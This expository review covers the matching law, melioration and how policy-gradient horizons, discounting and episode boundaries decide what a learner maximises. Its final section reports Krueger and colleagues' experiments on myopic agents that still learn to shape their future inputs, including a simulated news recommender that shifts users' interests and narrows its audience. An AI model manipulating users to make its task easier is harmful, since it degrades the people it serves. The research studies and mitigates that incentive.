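The theorem also implies that matching and maximising are the same strategy when the state contains everything about the past that affects the next reward and the next state. The reward for an action in a given state then depends on the task and not on the learner's policy, so the omitted payoff term is zero. The learner can still get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change to its policy makes things worse but a large one would help.

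Sakai and Fukai tested this with a task in which the last two choices affect the reward for the next one. A third identical choice in a row earns no reward, while every other combination is rewarded with a probability between 0.6 and 1. The best strategy is to repeat the pattern 1, 1, 2, 2, which gives an average reward of 0.90. A learner that observes only its last choice can get at most about 0.77, and one that observes neither can get at most about 0.64.

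Actor-critic learning reached the maximum when its state contained both past choices. When the state contained only one or neither, the best policy was ruled out, and the learner also missed the best of the remaining policies. Without any state, matching gives about 0.60 instead of the 0.64 that was possible.

Sakai and Fukai suggest that this is why so many species match. An animal cannot easily tell which of the countless combinations of past events, choices and rewards to track, so it will usually have the wrong state. They add that particular wrong states might explain undermatching and overmatching. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper contains no animal data to test them.

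### A separate player for each moment

Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) derive matching without any learning rule in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*. They treat one subject as a series of players, one for each trial. Each player makes a single choice, knows nothing about what earlier players did, and cares only about the reward on its own trial. They then ask which choices form a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

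Since all the players face the same problem with the same information, Loewenstein and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probabilities. To prove that one exists, they define an adjustment that raises the probability of any option that a single player would gain by switching to, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. With those probabilities, no option can offer a gain. If one did, the rescaling would lower the probability of some option that offers none, so the set would change.

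A player that ignores its effect on later rewards ends up matching, because it keeps choosing both options only if it expects the same reward from each. Otherwise, it would expect to do better by dropping the worse one.

In the Harvard game, the equilibrium is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. Each player gains by meliorating at the expense of the next ten, so all of them meliorate, though all would do better by cooperating. (Researchers have used a similar dilemma to test trained agents.)

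### The addiction example

Loewenstein and colleagues also work through a simple model of addiction, based on one by Herrnstein and Prelec. Let p be the share of recent days on which a person took a drug. Taking it today gives 0.9 − 0.7p units of pleasure, and doing something else gives 0.5 − 0.2p. Frequent use therefore reduces the pleasure from both options, but more so for the drug.

Someone who has never used the drug gets 0.9 from trying it and 0.5 from abstaining. A daily user gets only 0.2 from the drug and would get 0.3 from a day without it. The two options are equally pleasant when

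0.9 − 0.7p = 0.5 − 0.2p,

which gives p = 0.8. At this matching point, the person takes the drug on 80% of days and gets 0.34 a day. The average pleasure at any steady p is

R = p(0.9 − 0.7p) + (1 − p)(0.5 − 0.2p) = 0.5 + 0.2p − 0.5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.2, where the person gets 0.52. Complete abstinence gives 0.50. The numbers are illustrative, so no weight should go on the finding that a little drug use beats none.

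At the 20% mixture, a player who takes the drug gets 0.76 instead of 0.46, a gain of 0.30. Later players lose the same amount in total, spread over the days that today's choice still affects. If players ignore this loss, drug use rises until the drug is no more pleasant than the alternative. At that point, each day of drug use reduces later players' total reward by 0.60.

Using only one option always satisfies the matching formula, so always taking the drug and never taking it also satisfy it. Neither is an equilibrium, because in both cases a single player would gain by switching. Similarly, if two buttons give rewards with fixed probabilities, pressing only the worse one satisfies the matching law, but in long experiments people and animals generally come to prefer the better one. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore argue that the equilibrium predicts behaviour better than the matching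 law alone.

The equilibrium also implies that successive choices are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Loewenstein and colleagues report that correlations between choices are typically weak, but most players in the 2006 Harvard game tended to stay with a button after a reward and leave it after a failure.

A later machine learning paper has a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies problems in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. It shows that agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action the policy chooses is optimal given that the agent has that policy. The 20% mixture in the addiction example would not be ratifiable.

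### Restoring memory and concern for later rewards

People and animals do remember past choices and care about later rewards, and Loewenstein and colleagues do not intend their players as a literal model of psychology. They also consider players with one or both of these abilities. If players cannot see the history but value all later rewards equally, the best fixed mixture becomes an equilibrium. If they also see the full history, the best policy usually makes each choice depend on earlier ones and repeats in a cycle.

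The table applies all four combinations to three tasks. In the middle column, the choice is between an interval schedule and a ratio schedule, as in Prelec's example.

| What each player sees and values | Task with four payoffs, reward per trial | Interval against ratio, rewards per 100 trials | Harvard game, payments per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history, present reward only | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
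| No history, all later rewards | 0.45 | 4.40 | 0.67 |
| Full history, present reward only | 0.60 | 3.48 | 0.33 |
| Full history, all later rewards | 0.60 | 4.55 | 0.67 |

Whether memory or concern for the future helps more depends on the task. With the four payoffs, memory is enough, because taking the better immediate reward after each choice happens to produce the ideal alternation. In the Harvard game, memory doesn't help a player who values only the present, because the meliorating button gives a larger immediate reward after every history. In Prelec's example, concern for later rewards recovers most of the lost reward, and memory recovers a little more.

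The Harvard game also shows the limits of Sakai and Fukai's claim about correct states. Their actor-critic learner reaches the maximum because it takes the next state's value into account. With a discount factor of 0, it would meliorate even with a perfect record of its last ten choices.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that someone who has a memory and cares about the future may still behave like one of these isolated players because learning to do otherwise is difficult. In one human experiment, rewards depended on the last 40 choices between two options, which allows about a trillion different histories, too many for anyone to learn the reward that follows each one. A subject who ignores history and the later effects of their choices has far less to learn and settles on a policy sooner, though usually a worse one.

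A simpler explanation, that subjects wrongly believe their choices don't affect later rewards, accounts for the shift towards whichever option currently gives more reward, but not for a stable mixture of the two. Someone who believed that each option's reward was fixed should end up choosing the better one every time.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs apply to a series of separate trials with a fixed, finite set of options. Sakai and Fukai also require a finite number of states, and enough parameters for the learner to freely adjust its choice probabilities in each state. With too few parameters, changing a probability in one state can force a change in another, and the choice term can then be zero even when the payoffs are unequal.

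Their theorem shows where a learner can settle, but it does not guarantee that the learner gets there. Suppose an option gives more reward per use the more often the learner uses it. A learner that uses it slightly more than at the matching point will find it better than the alternatives, use it even more and move further from matching.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume the players know how rewards depend on past choices but cannot see which choices came before. The rule must not change over time, and averages over a long session must equal the expected payoffs.

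Neither proof shows that real animals match for these reasons. The fixed policy Gallistel proposes, for example, leads to the same settled behaviour without any attempt to maximise reward.

### When matching earns the maximum, or nearly

Matching is optimal when equal average rewards also imply equal marginal rewards, meaning the reward that a little more of each option would add. Prelec describes a family of schedules for which this is easy to check. If an animal responds at rate b, its reward rate is

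b/(db + a),

where d is the time the schedule requires for each reward and a is the number of responses it requires. The average reward per response is 1/(db + a). Differentiating the reward rate gives the marginal reward, a/(db + a)², which is a times the square of the average. If a is the same for both options, making the averages equal makes the marginal rewards equal too.

In Prelec's example, where matching is so costly, a is 1 for the interval option and about 33 for the ratio option.

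Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, extend the analysis to food sources that run out and refill. Their forager has no memory and visits each source at a fixed average rate. If refilling starts when the forager empties a source, as on interval schedules, matching is optimal no matter how the refilling times vary.

They also consider sources that refill regardless of the forager, like a pail left out in the rain, and sources where every visit sets back the refilling, like a beehive whose bees flee when someone comes for honey. Matching is still optimal if all the sources are of the same kind and their refilling times follow the same pattern, even if some refill faster than others. Otherwise, it generally isn't. The loss from matching is small if all the sources refill quickly but can be large if they refill slowly. In one beehive-like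 example, the best matching policy visits one source so often that it gets less from that source than it would with fewer visits.

A more general argument for matching is based on diminishing returns, where each additional unit of effort on an option adds less than the one before. Jan Kubanek published an analysis along these lines in 2017. But diminishing returns alone are not enough to make matching optimal. Suppose E units of effort yield E^0.5 from one option and E^0.25 from another, with one unit to divide between them. The marginal reward is 0.5 times the average for the first option and 0.25 times the average for the second, so no division can make both the averages and the marginal rewards equal across the options. Matching gives the first option 43% of the effort, while the best division gives it 69%, though matching still earns about 97% of the maximum.

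In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) found similarly small losses in 9,000 simulated situations with two to ten options and randomly chosen relations between effort and reward. The matching strategy first divided effort equally, then reallocated it in proportion to what each option had yielded. After that single adjustment, it earned 90.2% of the maximum on average. The algorithm Kubanek used to search for the maximum needed at least 16 evaluations to do as well. With ten options, matching still earned 85.3%, compared with 52.9% for a strategy that put all its effort into the option that looked best.

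A companion paper by Sakai and Fukai, *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008), also reports that matching yields about as much reward as the optimal strategy in many practical situations. An animal that matches may therefore lose little much of the time, and it avoids a long search for the optimal strategy.

In Kubanek's simulations, however, the reward from each option depended only on the effort spent on that option. In the addiction example, where using one option also reduces the reward from the other, matching earns about 65% of what the best steady mixture would, and in the Harvard game it earns 50%.

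## How the horizon of a gradient-based learner decides what it learns

Learners that ignore how their choices change later rewards can settle only where the matching law holds. Policy-gradient methods can account for some or all of that effect, and how much depends largely on settings the designer chooses. Seung showed that changing the length of a learning rule's memory for its own recent actions is enough to move it from matching to maximisation.

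### The REINFORCE rule and the eligibility trace

The rule is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. To apply it to the Harvard game, take a policy that presses the maximising button with probability p. The learner stores the log odds, q = ln(p/(1 − p)), so p stays between 0 and 1 however much q changes. Every press has an eligibility:

- 1 − p if the learner pressed the maximising button;
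- −p if it pressed the meliorating button.

With p = 0.25, these are +0.75 and −0.25. Because maximising presses are three times rarer, the average is zero.

The eligibility trace is the sum of the eligibilities of recent presses. It is positive when the learner has lately pressed the maximising button more often than p would predict. After each trial, the learner changes q by

η × payment × trace,

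where η is a small learning rate. A payment that follows unusually many maximising presses makes that button more likely in future, and a payment that follows unusually few makes it less likely.

Baxter and Bartlett (2011) explain why this works in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, which first appeared in 2001. Let P(x) be the probability that the policy produces a particular game x, and r(x) the total reward from that game. The expected reward is Σ r(x)P(x), and its derivative with respect to q is

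Σ r(x)P′(x) = Σ [r(x) × P′(x)/P(x)] P(x).

The right-hand side is the average of r × P′/P over games that the policy produces, so the learner can estimate it by playing. P(x) is the product of the probabilities of the learner's presses and the probabilities of the game's responses to them. The response probabilities for a given series of presses don't depend on q, so they drop out of P′/P. This leaves a sum with one term for each press, called the eligibility. The learner therefore needs neither a model of the game nor the information that the last ten presses matter.

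The trace can cover only the current press and the k before it, or it can fade, with the learner multiplying the old trace by a number β below 1 before adding each new eligibility. If the trace covers only the current press, the average change in q is proportional to the difference between the average rewards from the two buttons. Learning stops when the two averages are equal, which is the matching law. As the trace gets longer, the average change in q approaches the true gradient of the overall reward.

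A long trace credits each reward to many presses that had nothing to do with it. Seung describes the choice of trace length as a trade-off between bias (systematic error in the direction of learning) and variance (random error). A short trace has more bias but less variance, so matching can be a reasonable approximation for an animal that must learn quickly or keep up with a changing environment.

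### The break-even horizon in the Harvard game

With a trace that covers the current press and the k before it, each press gets credit for its own payment and for those of the next k trials. Compared with a meliorating press, a maximising press lowers its own expected payment by 1/3 and raises each of the next ten by 1/15. The average change in q per trial is therefore

η p(1 − p)(−1/3 + k/15), for k up to 10.

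The factor p(1 − p) is positive for any policy that uses both buttons, so the direction of learning depends only on the horizon k. The learner moves towards meliorating when k is below 5 and towards maximising when k is above 5. Crediting a press with rewards more than ten trials later doesn't alter the average change, because the press no longer affects those rewards.

It does add noise. Suppose the learner presses both buttons equally often and subtracts the average payment from each payment before using it. The subtraction reduces the variance and leaves the average direction unchanged. After T presses, the learner's estimate of the net credit for a maximising press has a standard error of roughly √((k + 1)/T). The last column of the table gives the number of presses after which the true net credit equals two standard errors.

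| Later trials credited (k) | Net credit for a maximising press | Direction of learning | Presses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | Meliorating | 36 |
| 3 | −2/15 | Meliorating | 900 |
| 5 | 0 | None | – |
| 6 | 1/15 | Maximising | 6,300 |
| 8 | 1/5 | Maximising | 900 |
| 10 | 1/3 | Maximising | 400 |
| 20 | 1/3 | Maximising | 760 |
| 100 | 1/3 | Maximising | 3,600 |

The most short-sighted learner reaches the wrong answer in about a tenth of the time the best-tuned learner takes to reach the right one. A learner with k = 6 moves in the right direction on average, but so weakly that an 800-trial game would usually end long before the trend became clear.

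With a fading trace, the credit for a payment l trials later shrinks to β^l, so the two buttons break even when

β + β² + … + β¹⁰ = 5,

which gives β of about 0.87, the same threshold as for the discount factor.

The simulations by Neth and colleagues roughly agree with this calculation, although their learner worked differently. It estimated each button's value from the average payment over a window of trials and always pressed the button with the higher estimate. They ran 500 simulated agents for each window length. With a window of one trial, the agents quickly learned to meliorate, and longer windows gradually shifted them towards maximising.

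Neth and colleagues describe the necessary horizon in two ways. In one passage, the learner has to credit each reward to the latest press and at least the four before it, which corresponds to k = 4. In another, it has to consider sequences of six or more choices, which corresponds to k = 5 if the sequence includes the latest press. In the policy-gradient calculation, meliorating has a small advantage at k = 4, and there is a tie at k = 5. Exact agreement is too much to expect, because an agent that always presses the better-looking button produces long runs of the same choice, which changes the comparison.

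A window of eight trials should be long enough on any of these counts, but it took more than 200 trials for 80% of the agents to find the best strategy, and about 10% never did. Unlucky early rewards, rather than the horizon, probably caused this by giving the maximising button the lower estimate, so that the agents stopped pressing it and could not correct the mistake.

### What sets the horizon in practice

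In most training methods, the discount factor, the use of value estimates and where episodes end determine the horizon, which has no setting of its own.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues aim to maximise the undiscounted total reward of simulated walking robots, and use the discount factor only to reduce variance. They describe delayed effects with a response function, which gives how much an action changes the expected reward at that step and each later one, relative to the policy's usual behaviour. For a policy that uses both buttons equally in the Harvard game, the response to a maximising press is −1/6 immediately, +1/30 on each of the next ten trials and 0 after that. Discounting multiplies the response l steps later by γ^l, which roughly amounts to ignoring effects much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away,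 or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

How long the horizon should be depends on the environment's "mixing time", which is roughly how long the past continues to affect the present. Baxter and Bartlett show that the bias is small if 1/(1 − β) exceeds this time. A companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), gives the bias as proportional to 1 − β and the variance as proportional to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 would thus make the bias ten times smaller and the variance a hundred times larger.

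Value estimates offer a way to reduce the variance without shortening the horizon. A value function V predicts the reward still to come from each state, and the learner judges an action by

δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(current state).

Bootstrapping means using a prediction in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. It removes much of the noise, but errors in the value estimate V become errors in the update. Schulman and colleagues combine bootstrapping with actual rewards by summing the temporal-difference errors δ, weighting the one l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. With λ = 0, the learner relies on V for everything after the immediate reward. With λ = 1, it uses the actual discounted rewards, and V serves only as a baseline. A γ below 1 introduces bias even if V is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if V is inaccurate.

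This difference disappears if the value function V lacks the relevant state. If V's input omits the last ten presses in the Harvard game, its predictions cancel out when the learner compares the buttons, leaving only rewards weighted by (γλ)^l. λ then acts as a second discount factor, and the learner maximises only if γλ is above about 0.87. With γ = 0.99, it maximises at λ = 0.95 (γλ ≈ 0.94) but meliorates at λ = 0.8 (γλ ≈ 0.79). If V's input included those presses and its predictions were accurate, the learner would maximise at either setting.

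Episode boundaries also limit the horizon, because REINFORCE resets the trace to zero at the end of each episode. This is harmless if the consequences also end there. But constant meliorating looks better than constant maximising over a block of ten trials, so a designer who splits one continuous Harvard game into short episodes builds that error into training. Suppose each episode lasts L trials, with L at least 10, and the record of the last ten presses carries over between episodes. Constant meliorating then gains L/3 of a payment per episode and loses (10L − 55)/15 within it, because 55 of the 10L instalments of the loss fall after the boundary. The gain equals the loss when L = 11. Even without discounting, the learner would therefore learn to meliorate if episodes were shorter than this and to maximise if they were longer.

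### The discounted update that most software uses

Common implementations of policy gradients also omit a discount factor that the theory requires. If the goal is to maximise the discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient has to include discounting in two places. A reward counts for less the longer it comes after an action, and an action counts for less the later it comes in the episode. The second discount, which these implementations leave out, multiplies the update for the action at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% by step 500, so a learner that included it would barely improve its later actions.

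Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the outer discount factor, and only one of the original papers mentions this. Without that factor, the learner gives every action in the episode equal importance but still discounts each action's consequences.

Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. Their example has two decisions, each with its own parameter. Choosing correctly both times earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns nothing. If a and b are the probabilities of choosing correctly at the first and second decisions, the update for the first is proportional to γb, because the reward is one step away, and the update for the second is proportional to a. In a true gradient, changing the second parameter must affect the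 first update as much as changing the first parameter affects the second update. Here the first effect is γ times the second, so the updates are not the gradient of any objective unless γ = 1.

An update that is not a gradient does not necessarily produce bad behaviour, so they also work out where this one leads in two small tasks. In one, the learner chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 1/2, it shows ordinary myopia, learning to take the immediate reward, which is best for the discounted return and worst for the undiscounted one.

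In the other task, a single parameter controls the learner's choice in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of +1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second, action 1 gives −2 and leads to a reward of +100, while action 2 gives +2 and leads to −100. A learner maximising only the first reward would choose action 1, and so would a far-sighted learner. But the common update adds up the immediate advantages in both states, and action 2's reward is 2 lower than action 1's in the first state but 4 higher in the second. The update therefore makes action 2 increasingly likely, until the policy is the worst possible for both the first reward and the long-run return.

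It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Nota and Thomas limit their result to one form of the update, without the extra terms and reused data that some of the eight algorithms include, and they acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why. If the policy has separate parameters for every state, and episodes can start in any state, the common update still converges to the best discounted return. The bad example depends on one parameter controlling the policy in several states, as happens to some degree in any neural network. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues show that the mismatch shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. They also cite experiments in which restoring the missing factor worsened performance on some tasks.

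None of this makes the learner more far-sighted. With γ below 0.87, it would meliorate in the Harvard game with or without the outer factor.

### Far-sighted learners that still fail

A designer who doesn't know how long consequences last can credit each press with every reward until the end of the game. In an 800-trial Harvard game, the average update then favours the maximising button, even though the learner never observes its recent choices and has no model of the task. But the updates have high variance, because a typical press gets credit for hundreds of payments that it did not affect. By the same calculation as in the table, the right direction for the update would become clear only after about 19 complete games, or 15,000 presses, compared with 400 presses for a learner with k = 10.

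Learning also depends on the current policy. The factor p(1 − p) in the update is 0.25 when the learner uses both buttons equally and about 0.01 when it presses the maximising button once in a hundred trials. From there, even a learner with k = 10 would need about 9,000 presses to detect the right direction. This is a failure of exploration, because the learner values later rewards correctly but hardly ever tries the action that produces them, although its behaviour looks exactly like that of a myopic learner.

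In the Harvard game, the learner would at least get there eventually, because every additional maximising press helps. Other tasks offer no such gradual path. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, use a "combination lock", in which each correct choice moves the learner one step forward and any mistake sends it back to the start. A learner choosing at random between two actions would make 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts. Until it has done so, every action earns the same reward, so a longer credit horizon gives it nothing more to learn from. (Park and colleagues avoid this problem by training on recorded data that covers the whole lock.)

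Policy gradients also search locally, improving a policy through small changes, and Baxter and Bartlett guarantee only that the method finds local optima. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which successful human players take at least 10,000 turns. Agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and rewarded for revealing new parts of the map. They visited one early branch of the dungeon in fewer than half of their games, probably because they had learned to keep descending and never go back. Descending reliably reveals new areas, while climbing back up brings reward only if the agent then finds the branch.

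Matthews and colleagues found that PPO's results improved steadily as they raised the discount factor to 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps. Above that, performance collapsed, which they attribute to variance. They then tried a hierarchical agent, in which a controller repeatedly sets how much weight a lower-level policy gives to five rewards, including those for food, armour and returning to earlier levels. This agent outperformed PPO at 0.9995 even when the controller's discount factor was close to 0.99, and changing the controller's discount factor made little difference.

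Matthews and colleagues conclude that their two-level agent succeeded mainly because it explored more, whereas researchers often credit the success of such agents to planning further ahead. The experiment suggests that poor exploration was limiting PPO in a way that a higher discount factor could not fix. It does not show that a horizon of 100 steps is enough for NetHack, because the lower-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout.

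### Short-horizon bias in learned optimisers

Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to automate the training of neural networks. Training reduces a network's error, or loss, in many small steps, and the learning rate sets their size. A program can tune the learning rate by simulating some training steps and checking which rate gives the lowest loss. Because a full training run takes too much computation to repeat thousands of times, such programs typically simulated only about a hundred steps.

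Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that choosing learning rates to minimise loss over a short horizon makes them far too low. They first used a simple problem with 1,000 parameters, where they could calculate the results exactly. A schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 4.25 for a schedule chosen to minimise the loss after 250 steps.

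The trade-off resembles the one in the Harvard game. The loss changes steeply with some combinations of parameters and gently with others. Random variation in the training data makes the parameters jump around in the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces these jumps, which lowers the loss immediately, but it also slows progress in the gentle directions, where most of the long-run improvement remains. The best schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, despite the higher loss during that time, and then lowered it.

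The bias needs both randomness and differences in steepness between directions. Wu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was optimal without randomness, and they proved that, for a basic version of the training method, it is also optimal when all directions are equally steep. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, a schedule tuned over 100 steps gave a training loss after 20,000 steps that was more than a thousand times that of a schedule tuned over the full period, though the difference in the number of mistakes was smaller.

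Later work narrowed the claim. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have observed the bias mainly for settings like the learning rate, which affect how fast training approaches its end point. Settings that change the end point seem less vulnerable, and several studies of them found no significant bias.

A somewhat longer horizon is not always better. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) points out that the bias need not fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. Suppose an action changes the reward by −1 immediately, +3 one step later and −4 the step after that. A learner that counts only the first effect rightly avoids the action, one that counts the first two prefers it, and one that counts all three avoids it.

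### Discounting and long-horizon credit since 2025

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a low discount factor means that the reward adds almost nothing to the value of early actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) therefore rules out lowering the discount factor for such tasks, but notes that raising it causes other problems, which researchers usually attribute to errors building up in the value estimates.

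Park and colleagues measured this build-up in undiscounted combination locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One learner bootstrapped after every step, and the other added up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors grew with distance from the goal because each estimate was trained on the next one, so small errors accumulated. Its performance also fell faster as the locks got longer. A discount factor of 1 gives distant rewards full weight, but this helps little if the estimates that carry those rewards back to earlier states are wrong.

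The same pattern appeared in four difficult simulated robot tasks. With up to a billion recorded steps, standard methods often stopped improving well short of success, and a network 35 times larger did not solve the problem. Bootstrapping over several steps at a time helped substantially on many of the tasks, as did splitting the policy into a part that sets intermediate goals and a part that reaches them, but no method mastered all four.

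If episodes are short enough, a designer can avoid discounting. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to complete tasks across simulated apps, with a fixed limit on the number of turns. Their method rewards each turn for the progress it makes. They compared discount factors of 0.95 and 1 on models of three sizes, with three training runs for each setting.

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
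|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The discounted runs varied a lot, so the three-point difference for the smallest model could be chance. The larger differences are more convincing, partly because a second training method also did better without discounting on the two larger models.

Ma and colleagues attribute the lost successes to a "length tax". With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a turn that comes 20 turns before success gets only 36% of the credit for the final reward. Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Attempts by the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models were 9% and 20% shorter, respectively, than those by models trained with a standard method. The lost successes were concentrated in the medium and hard tasks, where the model needed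 the extra turns.

Variance remains a problem after the discount is removed. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how, when a final reward credits every step equally, training can reinforce useless steps in successful attempts and discourage useful steps in failed ones. Longer episodes contain more steps that could be credited wrongly, so more precise credit should help them most. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) reports this pattern for agents doing simulated household tasks. Dividing credit more finely between actions raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in episodes of up to 5 actions and by 5.6 points in episodes of more than 20, though these figures come from a single training run.

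Another approach is to stop using closeness in time to judge what caused a reward. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) trains a model of the environment to explain outcomes, then moves credit to the actions the explanation identifies. In Crafter, a survival game, this method beat PPO at all eight tested combinations of discount factor and maximum episode length. Unlike REINFORCE, it needs a good enough learned model of the environment, so a mistaken explanation could credit the wrong action.

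## Experiments with agents trained only on present reward

Short-sighted players earn less money in the Harvard game, but a designer may sometimes want a short-sighted learner. Suppose a program that recommends articles earns a point whenever it correctly predicts what a user will click. It can earn more by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. A learner that counts only the present reward gains nothing from changing its users, because the benefit comes later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a discount factor of 0 is enough to produce such a learner, and found that the answer depends on the rest of the training procedure.

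### A dilemma between one step and the next

The main test in these experiments is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self, much like the game between successive players that Loewenstein and colleagues analysed. On each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
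|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 immediately and costs 1 on the next step, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2. Unusually, the designer wants the agent to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it has responded to later rewards that it was supposed to ignore.

The agent could not see its previous choice, and its policy was a single adjustable probability of defecting. With plain REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, it learned to defect, as intended, because each update credited a choice only with its immediate reward, and defecting earned 1/2 more than cooperating regardless of the previous choice.

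Krueger and colleagues built a similar test for a program that predicts two random numbers, both of which average 0. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. The program can accept an extra loss of about 0.25 now to make its next task easier. A program trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this.

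### How selection restores a longer horizon

Population-based training is a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including everything they have learned, and then makes small random changes to the settings. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to their tests and kept each learner's discount factor at 0. They scored each learner by its reward (or negative loss) on the last step before each round of copying. With large populations and frequent copying, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, and predictors learned to sacrifice present accuracy.

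The reward table shows why. An agent that cooperates with a steady probability c earns, on average,

c/2 − 1/2

per step, which rises as c rises. REINFORCE compares two choices by the same agent and favours defecting. Population-based training compares whole agents, and the more cooperative ones score higher because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and more frequent copying gives that agent more chances to spread.

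One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues propose is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner learner does. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected under this mechanism.

However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied agents after every step, so something else in the outer loop must also have contributed. The proposed explanation is that an agent's actions are correlated across steps. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its present reward.

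The paper illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step, while the new copy earns 1/2. The outer loop then copies one defector over the other, which changes nothing, so both earn −1/2 on the following step. The three remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors.

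### Cooperation without an outer loop

Correlation can also mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues trained one Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0. It chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average reward so far. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated on about 80 to 90% of steps.

The averages cover the agent's whole history, including periods when it preferred cooperating and others when it preferred defecting. If those periods are long, the expected rewards in each are as follows.

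| Choice the agent currently prefers | Average reward when it cooperates | Average reward when it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows. But most of the agent's experience of cooperating comes from the top row, and most of its experience of defecting comes from the bottom row. If it has spent about 94% of its time preferring to cooperate, both actions average about −0.05, and it has cooperated on about 89% of steps. If it spent more time cooperating, defecting would look better, and the agent would defect until the averages were level again. This rough calculation fits the cooperative runs, in which both estimates hovered around −0.07.

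Whether the agent learns to cooperate depends heavily on how it starts. In a larger set of 30 runs, every run began with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and with the previous choice set to "cooperate", and 10 ended in cooperation. Without a start of this kind, Q-learning always learned to defect. Cooperation could last once it was established, and Krueger and colleagues still observed it in runs of 50,000 steps.

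### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy after every step. An agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever agent enters that copy next. Cooperating lowers an agent's score relative to the others, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

The method reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain REINFORCE. The main exception was a population of ten agents with copying after every step, where cooperation reached up to 20%. The method also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

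Training only on present reward did not prevent a simulated news recommender from changing its users' interests and the mix of users. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users became more likely to return if the article at the top interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would choose. Adding population-based training made its predictions improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

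Some of this change would have happened anyway, because every recommendation in the simulation affects the users. But at the same accuracy, recommenders with population-based training changed their users more than those without it, which is evidence of an added incentive. This held only above 60% accuracy, and below that they caused less change. The results also depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on its composition changing faster than individual users' interests.

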